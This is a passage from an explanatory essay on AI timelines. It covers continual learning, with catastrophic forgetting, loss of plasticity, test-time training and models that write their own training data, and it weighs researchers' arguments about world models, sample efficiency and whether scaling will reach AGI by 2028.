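A model with two weights might estimate how many days a garage needs for an engine repair. Its estimate is *w*₁ + *w*₂ if the garage has to order a part, and *w*₁ alone if the part is in stock. Both weights start at zero. The model first trains on repairs with an ordered part, which take four days. Training raises both weights equally, to 2, and the estimate is correct. The model then trains on repairs with a part in stock, which take one day. Only *w*₁ affects that estimate, so training lowers *w*₁ to 1 and leaves *w*₂ at 2. The estimate for parts in stock is now correct, but the estimate for ordered parts has dropped to three days, although those repairs still take four.

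Weights of 1 and 3 would have produced both correct answers. Training on a mix of old and new examples would have found them, but that requires storing the old examples and paying to train on them again. Holding *w*₁ at 2 would have protected the old answer but made the new one impossible to learn. Researchers call this loss of old answers catastrophic forgetting. In a large network, one weight can contribute to many abilities, so training on one user's corrections can harm unrelated skills.

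A network can also become worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which a small image-recognition network was given thousands of tasks in a row, each to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 others. The network got up to 88% right on early tasks. The tasks did not get harder, but by the 2,000th it was doing little or no better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

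They found the same pattern in a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. On average it improved for about three million steps and then got much worse. After 20 million steps it failed at every attempt, although nothing in its surroundings had changed.

Many units in these networks had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become too similar to each other. A new network has random weights, so its units respond in many different ways and training can build on the useful ones. Long training uses up that variety. Adam, a standard method for adjusting the size of training steps, and some other popular techniques made the problem worse. A penalty on large weights reduced it.

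It is unclear how much loss of plasticity matters for large language models. Dohare and colleagues found that it is often severe over many tasks but may not occur over a few, and that it was worst in the smallest networks. They could not study language models systematically, because the experiments take thousands of times as much computation as training one network. A commercial model that gets only a few rounds of extra training before it is replaced might never lose much plasticity. Forgetting is the more pressing problem, because a single update can cause it.

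### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues, who include Sutton, also proposed a remedy for lost plasticity. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error. Their version, continual backpropagation, also resets a few little-used units as training goes on. For every unit it keeps a running utility score:

*u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|

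Here *h* is the unit's output, and the sum covers the weights on its connections to the next layer. A unit gets a low score if its output is usually close to zero or if those weights are all close to zero.

Occasionally, the algorithm picks the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. This barely changes the network's output, because the old unit was contributing little and the new one contributes nothing yet. Ordinary training then strengthens the new unit's connections if they prove useful. A new unit has a score of zero, so the algorithm doesn't reset it again until it has had a set number of updates. Resets are rare. In one experiment, the last layer had 512 units and a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000 per step, so the algorithm replaced about one of those units every 200 steps.

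Continual backpropagation worked on small networks. An 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 kinds of image, five at a time. With ordinary training, it ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. Continual backpropagation removed this loss of accuracy. In the two-picture tasks, it kept the network learning throughout the test.

These results don't show that the algorithm prevents forgetting. In the 100-image experiment, the network kept training on all the old images because the researchers wanted to study plasticity alone. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable", but his cure is different and begins with giving every weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. Most weights would then barely move, and a new example would change only the ones that need to change. Amii's *The OaK Architecture*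 (2025) describes a system that learns these step sizes through "online cross-validation", which roughly means checking against each new example whether a larger or smaller step would have worked better.

Oak Lab plans to combine learned step sizes with the creation of new units, which Sutton hopes to do in the next couple of years. Javed thinks the company would have to train a new foundation model from scratch, because a network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. He expects results to get worse before they get better. The new approach would replace present methods rather than add to them, so even if it works by 2028, it might not have caught up with the leading models. The theory is also at an early stage, and researchers are still trying to establish when networks will lose the ability to learn, in work such as *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*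 (2026).

### Test-time training

Other researchers let a model change some of its weights while it reads an input. Most language models are transformers, which store the tokens in their context and retrieve information from them through a mechanism called attention. A test-time-training layer replaces that store with a small network, *M*. For each token, the model computes a key *k*, which works like a label, and a value *v*, the content to remember. The layer adjusts *M* by gradient descent to reduce the error ‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖². The model can recall the content later by giving *M* a query that resembles the key. *M* stays the same size however long the text is, so it must compress the text.

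*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compared a model of this kind with a standard transformer on tests of language and common sense. It did worse than the transformer at 760 million weights, but at 1.3 billion it averaged 55.6% against the transformer's 53.4%. These scores show that the method can produce a decent language model, but not that it can learn a job. The small network normally starts from the same initial weights for each new text, so it loses what it learned in earlier sessions.

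Researchers have since worked mainly on making such memories last over longer texts. *Proteus* (2026) reduced the decline in several designs, including Google's Titans, which updates a memory network as it reads. Its models were no larger, at 760 million and 1.3 billion weights.

### Layers that update at different speeds

*Nested Learning*, mainly by researchers at Google, proposes a design that takes this idea further. Behrouz and colleagues regard a transformer as combining two extremes. Attention takes in every new token immediately but loses it when the context ends. The feed-forward layers, which store knowledge from training, never change afterwards. The proposed design, Hope, replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. For a block with an interval of *C* tokens, the software adds up the corrections over that interval and then changes the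 block's weights once.

A block that updates often adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, while one that updates rarely retains it for longer. If an update erases something from one block, another may still hold it and can help restore it. Only a few blocks are due for an update at any moment, which limits the computation needed. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off more generally: frequent updates may fit the model to passing noise, and infrequent ones make it slow to respond.

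To test the design, Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models learned new categories of text, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers, more accurately than unconverted models with the same extra training. The researchers also had models learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context and translate them into English. When the models learned only one language, the unconverted model did about as well as Hope or somewhat worse. When they learned both in sequence, the unconverted model's translations became much worse, while a version of Hope with three extra memory levels did almost as well as the unconverted model had with a single language.

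The language test is some evidence against relying on context alone. But the models tested were small, and leading commercial models use their context much better, so they may not show the same drop.

Behrouz and colleagues also trained models from scratch. With 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 58.0% on the tests of language and common sense, 4.7 points more than the transformer. Removing the multi-speed blocks lowered average accuracy by less than one point, so most of that advantage came from other parts of the design. The transformer was still better at recalling details from its input. The researchers also do not believe they have solved forgetting in general. A network of limited size must compress what it learns and eventually discard old knowledge to make room for new.

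A follow-up paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), addresses this limit on capacity. It argues that Hope only postpones forgetting, and adds a "sleep" phase in which the model takes in little or no new input. During sleep, the model unlocks some unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned, leaving the slower block's older weights unchanged. The model then "dreams" by writing practice data about its new knowledge and training on it. The researchers report that sleep helped models learn new facts, learn from a few examples and handle long texts.

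*VisionHOPE* (2026) ran into another difficulty when it applied Hope to images. Each update needs an error to reduce. In text, next-token prediction provides one at every step, but images have no equally natural target. Office work has a related problem, because a model could train itself to predict the next word in a company's emails without learning which of its own replies were good.

### Models that write their own training data

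A model can also turn new information into training examples for itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a system that does this. Given a passage, the model writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. Software fine-tunes the model on this text and then tests it with questions. The model receives a reward if its answers improve, so over many rounds it learns to write more useful self-edits.

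SEAL still forgets. When the researchers applied self-edits in sequence, performance on earlier tasks gradually declined but did not collapse. Training the system also takes a lot of computation, because testing a self-edit requires updating a model first. The rewards depend on a suitable set of questions and answers, which most workplaces don't provide. The researchers suggest that a model could write the questions too.

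*STABLE* (2025) added a gate that checks each proposed edit for signs of forgetting and, if necessary, rejects it or scales it down. The dreaming phase in *Language Models Need Sleep* also has a model write its own practice data, so by 2026 the two lines of research had begun to merge.

Patel had considered something similar in his 2025 essay. A user would give general feedback, and the model would invent practice problems and train on them. He thought this sounded very hard and might not work for many kinds of task.

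Greenblatt answered that people don't learn that way either. He thinks they mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. A model could do the same through reinforcement learning, using comments from colleagues and its own judgement of the result. It would currently do so worse than a person, because it judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each attempt. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree and saw AI systems improving at both. If he is right, there may be no single missing algorithm for learning on the job.

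### Notes, long contexts and frequent retraining

Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and rely on saved notes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, condenses a long session into a summary so that the model can continue. These methods cannot damage the network's existing skills, and they work with the largest commercial models. The published tests of the experimental methods above all used much smaller models.

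Patel found in 2025 that summaries lost too much. Claude Code would often undo an improvement he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected the problem to be worse outside software, where less of what a worker knows is written down.

The volume of information an assistant would have to remember is probably not the main problem by itself. If a new employee hears and reads 150 words a minute for 1,000 working hours, or about six months, the total is nine million words. That is about 12 times what fits into a context window of a million tokens, but much of it would be repetition, and the assistant could leave most of the rest in files until it was needed.

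Skills that people cannot put into words are harder to store. An editor can write down that the host dislikes slow openings, but explaining what makes an opening slow is much harder. But notes can contain examples as well as rules. Patel's models improved after he rewrote their paragraphs, so software that saved his rewrites and loaded them next time should keep at least part of that improvement. It is an open question how well this would work for skills that take a person months to learn.

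Companies can also retrain a model often. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, updates its autocomplete model on large batches of data from many users. Javed counts this as continual learning, and the large batches reduce forgetting. But he considers it an inefficient way to teach a model something specific, because each user's corrections compete with those of perhaps 100,000 others. A company could pay for its own copy of the model, but each update would then use much less data, which would increase the risk of forgetting.

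One of the writers of *AI 2027* expects companies to start with frequent retraining and improve on it. In that scenario, the leading company adds a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. The method is crude in early 2027, and a more elegant one replaces it by mid-year.

Retraining and notes could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Retraining can teach a model skills that thousands of customers need, such as how to use a new accounting program. Notes can record that one customer closes its books on the 25th. Neither works well for a skill that matters in only one workplace and nobody there can explain, such as sensing what a particular podcast's audience will enjoy. The argument from on-the-job learning is strongest for work that depends heavily on such skills.

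### Whether ordinary engineering will be enough

Existing continual-learning methods already help in at least one narrow industrial setting. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines models that predict when machines at the engineering company Bosch need maintenance. Over five years, the company introduced 25 product configurations, and it could not keep all the old sensor data or repeatedly retrain on it. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included simple fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. But these models had one well-defined thing to predict, and their predictions could eventually be checked, whereas an AI office assistant has many different tasks and often never gets clear feedback on them.

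Patel expects continual learning to be solved gradually. In December 2025, in a passage that a reader later quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he compared it with in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and researchers were still improving five years later. He expected AI companies to release early versions of continual learning soon, but thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years. In his June essay, he had used the gap between GPT-4 and o1, which he put at two years, to show that even simple ideas can take a long time to get working.

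In June 2025, Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human. The *AI 2027* writer who replied to him agreed with much of his essay but gave the same odds for the end of 2028, because he expected automated AI research to bring the advance forward by several years. Greenblatt's median for dramatic change was about 2032, like Patel's, but he too thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best humans.

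Patel has since adopted a similar view. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Yet he now expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a program can check, and automated researchers could then give models the general abilities they lack. He still accepts both premises of the original argument but now infers a much shorter delay from them. Someone who shares his view of today's models therefore needs a further reason to rule out AGI by the end of 2028, such as doubt that AI can automate AI research by then.

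## The argument for world models and more efficient learning

Even a model that kept learning after training might learn too inefficiently to become an AGI. Several researchers think today's methods lack a basic principle, though they disagree about which one. Yann LeCun wants systems that predict the results of their own actions, and François Chollet wants systems that search for programs. Ilya Sutskever and Steven Byrnes think people have a better way of learning than any current machine.

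### LeCun's world models

LeCun left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion by April 2026. That month Brown University (2026) quoted him as saying it was "complete BS" to count on language models reaching human-level intelligence. At a summit in Paris that summer, he granted that these models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for data such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). His list of requirements, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, begins with world models learned from the senses and also includes consistent memory, planning and reasoning. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions.

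A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. A video has far too many possible next frames for that, and many of the differences between them are unpredictable and unimportant. A driver doesn't need to know how each leaf on a roadside tree will move. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), therefore predicts a summary of the next scene instead of its pixels.

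A network called an encoder turns the present observation *x* into a list of numbers, and does the same for a later observation *y*. A second network, the predictor, takes the summary of *x* and an action *a*, and estimates the summary of *y*. Training reduces the squared distance between the estimate and the real summary:

*L* = ‖Pred(Enc(*x*), *a*) − Enc(*y*)‖²

The encoder can leave out the leaves, because this loss doesn't reward it for keeping unpredictable details. But it could reach a loss of zero by giving the same numbers for every scene, and it would then have learned nothing, a failure known as collapse. Some versions of JEPA prevent this by computing Enc(*y*) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which the error doesn't adjust directly. Others add a penalty if the numbers vary too little between scenes or duplicate one another.

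To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and uses the predictor to simulate many sequences of actions. It chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

Meta researchers, including LeCun, tried this in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could make robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, though these tasks were very simple.

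Much digital work may not need a separate world model. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 essay, points out that a programming agent can run a command and see what happens. Running the command is more accurate than predicting its result and often takes fewer resources. The commenter also suspects that large pretrained networks already contain implicit world models that they use to plan. Simulation is more valuable when a trial is slow or a mistake is costly, as with a robot carrying a glass or a company designing a factory. LeCun's case is therefore strongest for physical work. Hassabis's definition of AGI includes physical work, but the test for TED-AI covers only remote jobs.

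### Compounding errors

LeCun also argues that any system that writes its answer one token at a time will eventually stray from a correct answer. Suppose each step has a probability *e* of an error that ruins the answer, and that errors are independent. The chance of getting through *n* steps without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, the chance is about 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Under these assumptions, a model that reasons for thousands of tokens should almost never be right.

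The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that no error can be undone. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and an agent that writes faulty code can see the test fail. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. Its chance of success is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Extra steps can also raise accuracy if the model uses them to check its work, which is why longer reasoning helped o1 and its successors.

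METR's three-hour time horizon for Mythos, at 80% success, allows a rough estimate of how rare lasting errors have become. If Mythos wrote 100,000 tokens during a task of that length, it made an uncorrected error that caused the task to fail about once in every 450,000 tokens. The true token count could be several times larger or smaller, but no plausible count brings the error rate near 1% per token.

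Errors that a model can't recognise still compound. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave Patel a familiar example in *Ilya Sutskever*. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first, and taking more steps doesn't help it escape this loop.

Errors also build up in LeCun's own design, because a predictor that simulates 100 steps ahead feeds each estimate into the next. The system keeps these errors under control by observing the world again after every action, much as a programming agent does by running tests. Compounding error is therefore a reason to build systems that check their work, but not a good reason to prefer world models to language models.

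### Chollet's program search

Chollet created the ARC puzzles, which test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with practice data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over the tasks it learns to do, of

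generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when a task differs greatly from anything the system has practised. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

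Chollet proposes searching for a short program that explains the examples. In a puzzle with coloured grids, the program might find the largest shape, rotate it and change its colour. The computer can run each candidate on the examples and reject any that gives a wrong answer. Testing every candidate is usually infeasible, because 50 basic operations can form 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, six-step programs. Chollet wants to use a neural network to predict which operations are promising. If it narrows the choice to three at each step, only 3⁶, or 729, programs remain.

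In 2024, before the first reasoning models, Chollet said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted in October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. His view of OpenAI's systems changed within months. In December 2024 he wrote that the company's o3 model seemed to search through programs written in natural language, with a language model guiding the search. Current agents also write real programs, test them and revise the ones that fail.

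Part of what Chollet wanted may therefore have been added to language models. But the search still needs a reliable test of each candidate, which is available for grid puzzles but not for much office work. Chollet's complaint about efficiency also still applies, because a model can be excellent at search after training on an enormous number of similar problems.

### Whether people really learn from less

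Sutskever makes that complaint about models in general, telling Patel in November 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. Companies choose training tasks partly to raise models' scores on public tests, so those scores can rise faster than the models' usefulness at work.

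The usual evidence that humans learn more efficiently than models is the number of words each has been exposed to. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, whereas frontier models train on tens of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion words, has had 150,000 times as much language as the child. The figures for this comparison come from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which puts the ratio at only about 10,000 and argues that even this gap is mostly an illusion.

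One objection is that the child learns much less from 100 million words than the model learns from its training data. The model, unlike the child, can discuss tax law in dozens of languages. Sutskever accepts this but says that people understand what they know more deeply. He thinks that by age 15 they no longer make some of the mistakes that models make.

The child also sees, hears and touches things. The essay estimates that this experience, converted into tokens, would match or exceed a frontier model's training data. One reader put the upper limit on the sensory data a person takes in by early adulthood at 4 × 10¹⁷ bits, around 600 times as much as 20 trillion tokens of text. Most of it is highly repetitive, though. Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, replied that people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except where sight is directly relevant. Gwern similarly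 writes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that deaf and blind people may do worse on language tasks, but their ability to solve new problems is often normal. The volume of sensory data therefore probably explains little of the gap.

Evolution is harder to dismiss as an explanation for how quickly people learn. The essay describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which people played a simple video game whose ladders, enemies and other objects had been made to look unfamiliar. The time they needed rose from under two minutes to over 20. Most of these changes hardly affected a learning program that lacked human expectations. People learn such games quickly largely because they start with the right assumptions, some inherited and some learned in childhood.

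Sutskever agrees that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily. But he notes that they also learn mathematics and programming well, and neither existed for nearly all of human evolution. He infers that people have better general learning machinery than AI models. This argument is good but not decisive, because a programmer can reuse much older abilities, such as planning a sequence of actions. The size of the genome also supports his view. At less than a gigabyte, it can't contain anything like the knowledge in a trained network, but it could hold a good learning method and some very useful hints.

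Perhaps the brain needs less data simply because it is bigger. It has roughly 100 trillion connections, more than the number of weights in current models, and large networks do learn more from each token. A formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study shows how much this might help. It gives the error of a language model with *N* weights and *D* training tokens as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

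*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other terms are the error added by limited network size and limited data. When developers divide computing power optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total error. With β at 0.28, the developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. A comment on *Scaling hypothesis 2* makes the same argument with rounder numbers, comparing a reduction by a factor of about 10 with a gap of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The formula comes from ordinary models trained on each text about once, so other training methods could reduce the data further.

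Children can also ask questions and seek out what they don't know. In theory this could explain the whole gap, because a learner that picks its examples well may need exponentially fewer of them. But Gwern observes that what children choose to look at doesn't seem very informative.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that people adapt to driving after nearly two decades of other learning, rather than learning it in 30 hours. A fairer comparison would give a machine similar experience before it learned to drive. Byrnes answers that no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive from 30 hours of practice, even after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. If one could, he thinks companies would have used it instead of spending years on self-driving cars. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing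 method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over 1,000 times the memory of a Tesla's computer, and two years is still much more than 30 hours. The essay also concedes that a few ideas are still missing, particularly for training a good world model.

The gap is therefore probably smaller than 150,000 but still large, and it may not have shrunk much. Patel wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that it wasn't clear training had become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thought AI companies had mostly broadened and improved the data.

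For many jobs this hardly matters. A company can pay for the data once and run millions of copies of the model, so a skill that takes 10,000 times as much practice can still be cheap. The weakness is more serious where the data don't exist, as in a new field of science. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* gives AI research as an example. Automated researchers will start with plenty of human writing about transformers, but none about a technique they have just invented. Forethought expects data shortages to slow such researchers without stopping them.

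### Why reinforcement learning did not satisfy Tworek

Jerry Tworek was among the strongest believers in reinforcement learning at OpenAI. He thought that enough of it was the last thing language models needed, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on a video interview, explains why he changed his mind. Test scores rose and reasoning improved, but much of the progress made in the lab did not carry over reliably to use outside it. Researchers were designing training tasks and tests around the same skills, while users brought vague requests and unanticipated combinations of problems.

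Part of the difficulty is that a model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, it is corrected on every token. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single mark of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. Developers have still come to depend on reinforcement learning. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says they scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then turned to reinforcement learning after making little further progress with pretraining.

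Byrnes (2026) argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that most of a model's ability still comes from imitating human text. One reader inferred from the essay that reinforcement learning may mainly teach a model when to use reasoning strategies it already knows. If so, more reinforcement learning would be of limited help on problems that need a new strategy.

Sutskever suggested value functions to Patel as a partial remedy. A value function is a network that estimates, partway through a task, how well the task is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. With a value function, a model that abandons a line of reasoning after 1,000 steps could likewise learn from that immediately. Patel replied that DeepSeek had found such estimates hard to learn for reasoning tasks. Sutskever expects researchers to manage it, but says value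 functions only speed up learning that is possible without them. He thinks some deeper principle underlies human generalisation, but declined to describe his ideas about it.

Tworek now wants to build the ability to learn into the network's architecture. He points out that people learn in more than one way. Someone practising football tries a kick, sees where the ball goes and adjusts, which is close to reinforcement learning. Someone studying mathematics may read a definition and think until it fits with what they already know, without any external reward. Tworek founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. Anil adds that a transformer passes each token through at most about 100 layers, so it must write out more tokens to think for longer. He considers this a patch for a shallow network. Neither insists on abandoning the transformer completely.

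Tworek's reversal deserves some weight because he saw the experiments from the inside and gave up a view he had held strongly. But he also has a company to promote, and reinforcement learning for reasoning had been public for little more than a year when his date for AGI passed. Missing such an early deadline doesn't necessarily mean the method has reached its limit, since developers can still add vaguer and more varied practice tasks. Better evidence would come from testing whether training a model on some kinds of work improves its performance on kinds it has never practised.

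### Byrnes and the algorithm in the brain

Byrnes (2025) takes the most radical position in *Foom & Doom 1*. He doesn't expect language models to reach AGI, even with more reinforcement learning and better surrounding software. He thinks they lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence", and he cites the human brain as evidence that such a core exists.

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million similar units. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The design has to fit in the genome, and it changed little after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet it let humans develop farming, science and rockets, none of which it evolved for. Neuroscientists don't agree on how it works. Byrnes argues that if any theory were complete, someone could turn it into a program with human abilities.

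He guesses that such a program could run, and even train, on one gaming graphics card. Once it did anything impressive, he expects that making it superintelligent would take at most about 30 person-years of further research and two calendar years. He says language models became useful early because they could imitate people, but a brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing. By the time it could do useful intellectual work, most of the hard problems would already be solved.

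On this view, a steady trend in language-model scores can't be used to predict when AGI will come, and there might be no visible progress until shortly before it does. In mid-2025, Byrnes estimated that the new paradigm was "probably" five to 25 years away. He doubted it would take less than five years, but wouldn't rule that out.

In the longest reply beneath the essay, a commenter accepts that a new paradigm could be very different but not that it would arrive so suddenly. The commenter expects researchers to have a weak version first, run it on huge clusters and probably combine it with language models, so it would do useful work long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter also estimates, from results for the board game Go, that even programs that learn from scratch needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human level to a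 strongly superhuman one. A gradual arrival seems more likely than Byrnes's sudden one, because companies with large data centres would have good reason to use them on an early prototype.

Other readers of *Foom & Doom 1* doubt that the cortex contains anything so different. Several rival architectures, such as Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as transformers, which one reader takes as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another replies that these designs may share a flaw. A third thinks the cortex and the transformer do much the same job of building a predictive model, and that AI lacks the older brain structures beneath the cortex.

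That last suggestion would make AGI much easier to reach. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's view of the brain as a learning system and a steering system, which supplies innate drives. If the steering system is what AI lacks, developers might be able to add a version of it to existing models. Sutskever mentions a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever thinks emotions may act as a built-in value function and might be simple enough for people to map.

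It is also unclear why the discovery should come soon. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its algorithm, and a failure of language models wouldn't bring them any closer. The best answer in the comments is that experiments are getting cheaper. In 2025 an experiment with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and the commenter expected that to fall to $30,000 within five years. Many more teams could then test ideas at full scale. Even so, the commenter didn't think such reasons alone justified putting the chance of AGI within ten years much above 25%.

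Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. The comparison now also suggests that a problem can stay open for generations and then be solved quickly, perhaps by the language models that Byrnes expects to remain ordinary research tools.

### When past success with scale is a good guide

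Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses the age of earlier breakthroughs to estimate how soon any missing breakthrough might arrive. It applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years has an even chance of lasting another *a*. A common version puts the probability that it will end within *t* years at *t*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is about nine years old, so this formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. It gives a chance of about 18% by the end of 2028, or about 11% for an advance as important as modern deep learning.

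Those are the chances of a discovery, which would still have to lead to AGI. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, though Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that delay to scaling up, and companies already have the data centres. Sutskever pointed out that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips. Patel replied that people adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger scales, and a small experiment can't show which of 50 new ideas will do that. Eighteen per cent is a reasonable starting point for the chance of the discovery alone, but the rule uses only a date, and AI researchers, human or automated, may now find ideas faster.

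The more common reply to these critics is that nothing is missing, because, as Kokotajlo observed, AI has kept passing its supposed limits. Gwern, in *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, mocked the habit of calling scale a dead end when "the curves have not bent". It is reasonable to infer continued progress in an ability that already improves steadily with scale, provided developers can keep increasing whatever drives the improvement. Forecasters who doubted AI's prospects in mathematics after o1 appeared should have given this argument more weight.

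The record is less convincing as evidence that every remaining weakness will be overcome. People remember the barriers that fell, but LeCun can still point to the lack of household robots and of cars that drive themselves everywhere. Some barriers also turned out to be poor tests of general intelligence. A commenter on *A Bear Case* recalls that people once thought chess required it, until computers won without it. Scale alone also did not overcome every barrier, as o1 showed.

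The argument from scaling is weakest on sample efficiency. The formula that best describes past scaling predicts that making models larger will, by itself, reduce the data they need by less than a factor of ten. Someone who expects scaling to produce AGI by 2028 should therefore expect companies to find or generate enough training data for almost every kind of cognitive work, rather than expect larger models to learn as efficiently as people.

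## Tests of whether current models learn from experience

Critics who think today's models lack a proper way of learning predict that a model won't get much better at an unfamiliar job by doing it. Ordinary benchmarks can't test this, because the model starts afresh on each question. In 2026 several groups built tests in which a model works through related tasks, or plays the same game repeatedly, and can use what it found out earlier. In almost all of these tests the weights stay fixed, so the model can learn only through its context window or its notes.

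### Separating learning from ability

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sequences of tasks, each with a hidden pattern that a model could not know from its training. In one sequence, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The model can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of that budget it leaves unused. A model that works out the conventions early should need fewer queries later. Halfway through, some table names and column formats change, so part of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

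In the other sequences, models fix problems in one codebase, map radio transmitters from repeated scans, estimate patients' survival in a series of clinical studies, forecast furniture sales, and play poker against an opponent with exploitable habits.

To measure learning, the researchers run each system twice: once with its memory intact, and once with its memory wiped before every task. If *r* is the average reward with memory, *r*₀ the average without it, and *r*ₘₐₓ the highest average possible, the normalised gain is

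(*r* − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀)

Suppose model A needs three queries for every database question, whether or not it remembers earlier questions. Its reward is 1 − 3/15, or 0.8, in both runs, so its gain is zero. Model B needs 12 queries without memory, for a reward of 0.2, but averages 7.5 with memory, for a reward of 0.5. If the highest possible reward is 1, its gain is 0.3 out of a possible 0.8, or 37.5%. Model A earns a much higher reward even though it has learned nothing from earlier questions. An employer would still choose A for a short job, but B might overtake it on a long one if it kept needing fewer queries.

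The measure is unreliable when a model already scores close to the maximum. If it scores 0.95 without memory, a chance difference of 0.02 between the two runs looks like a gain of 40%, because only 0.05 was left to gain. Asawa and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which every system should start well below the maximum.

### Results from Continual Learning Bench

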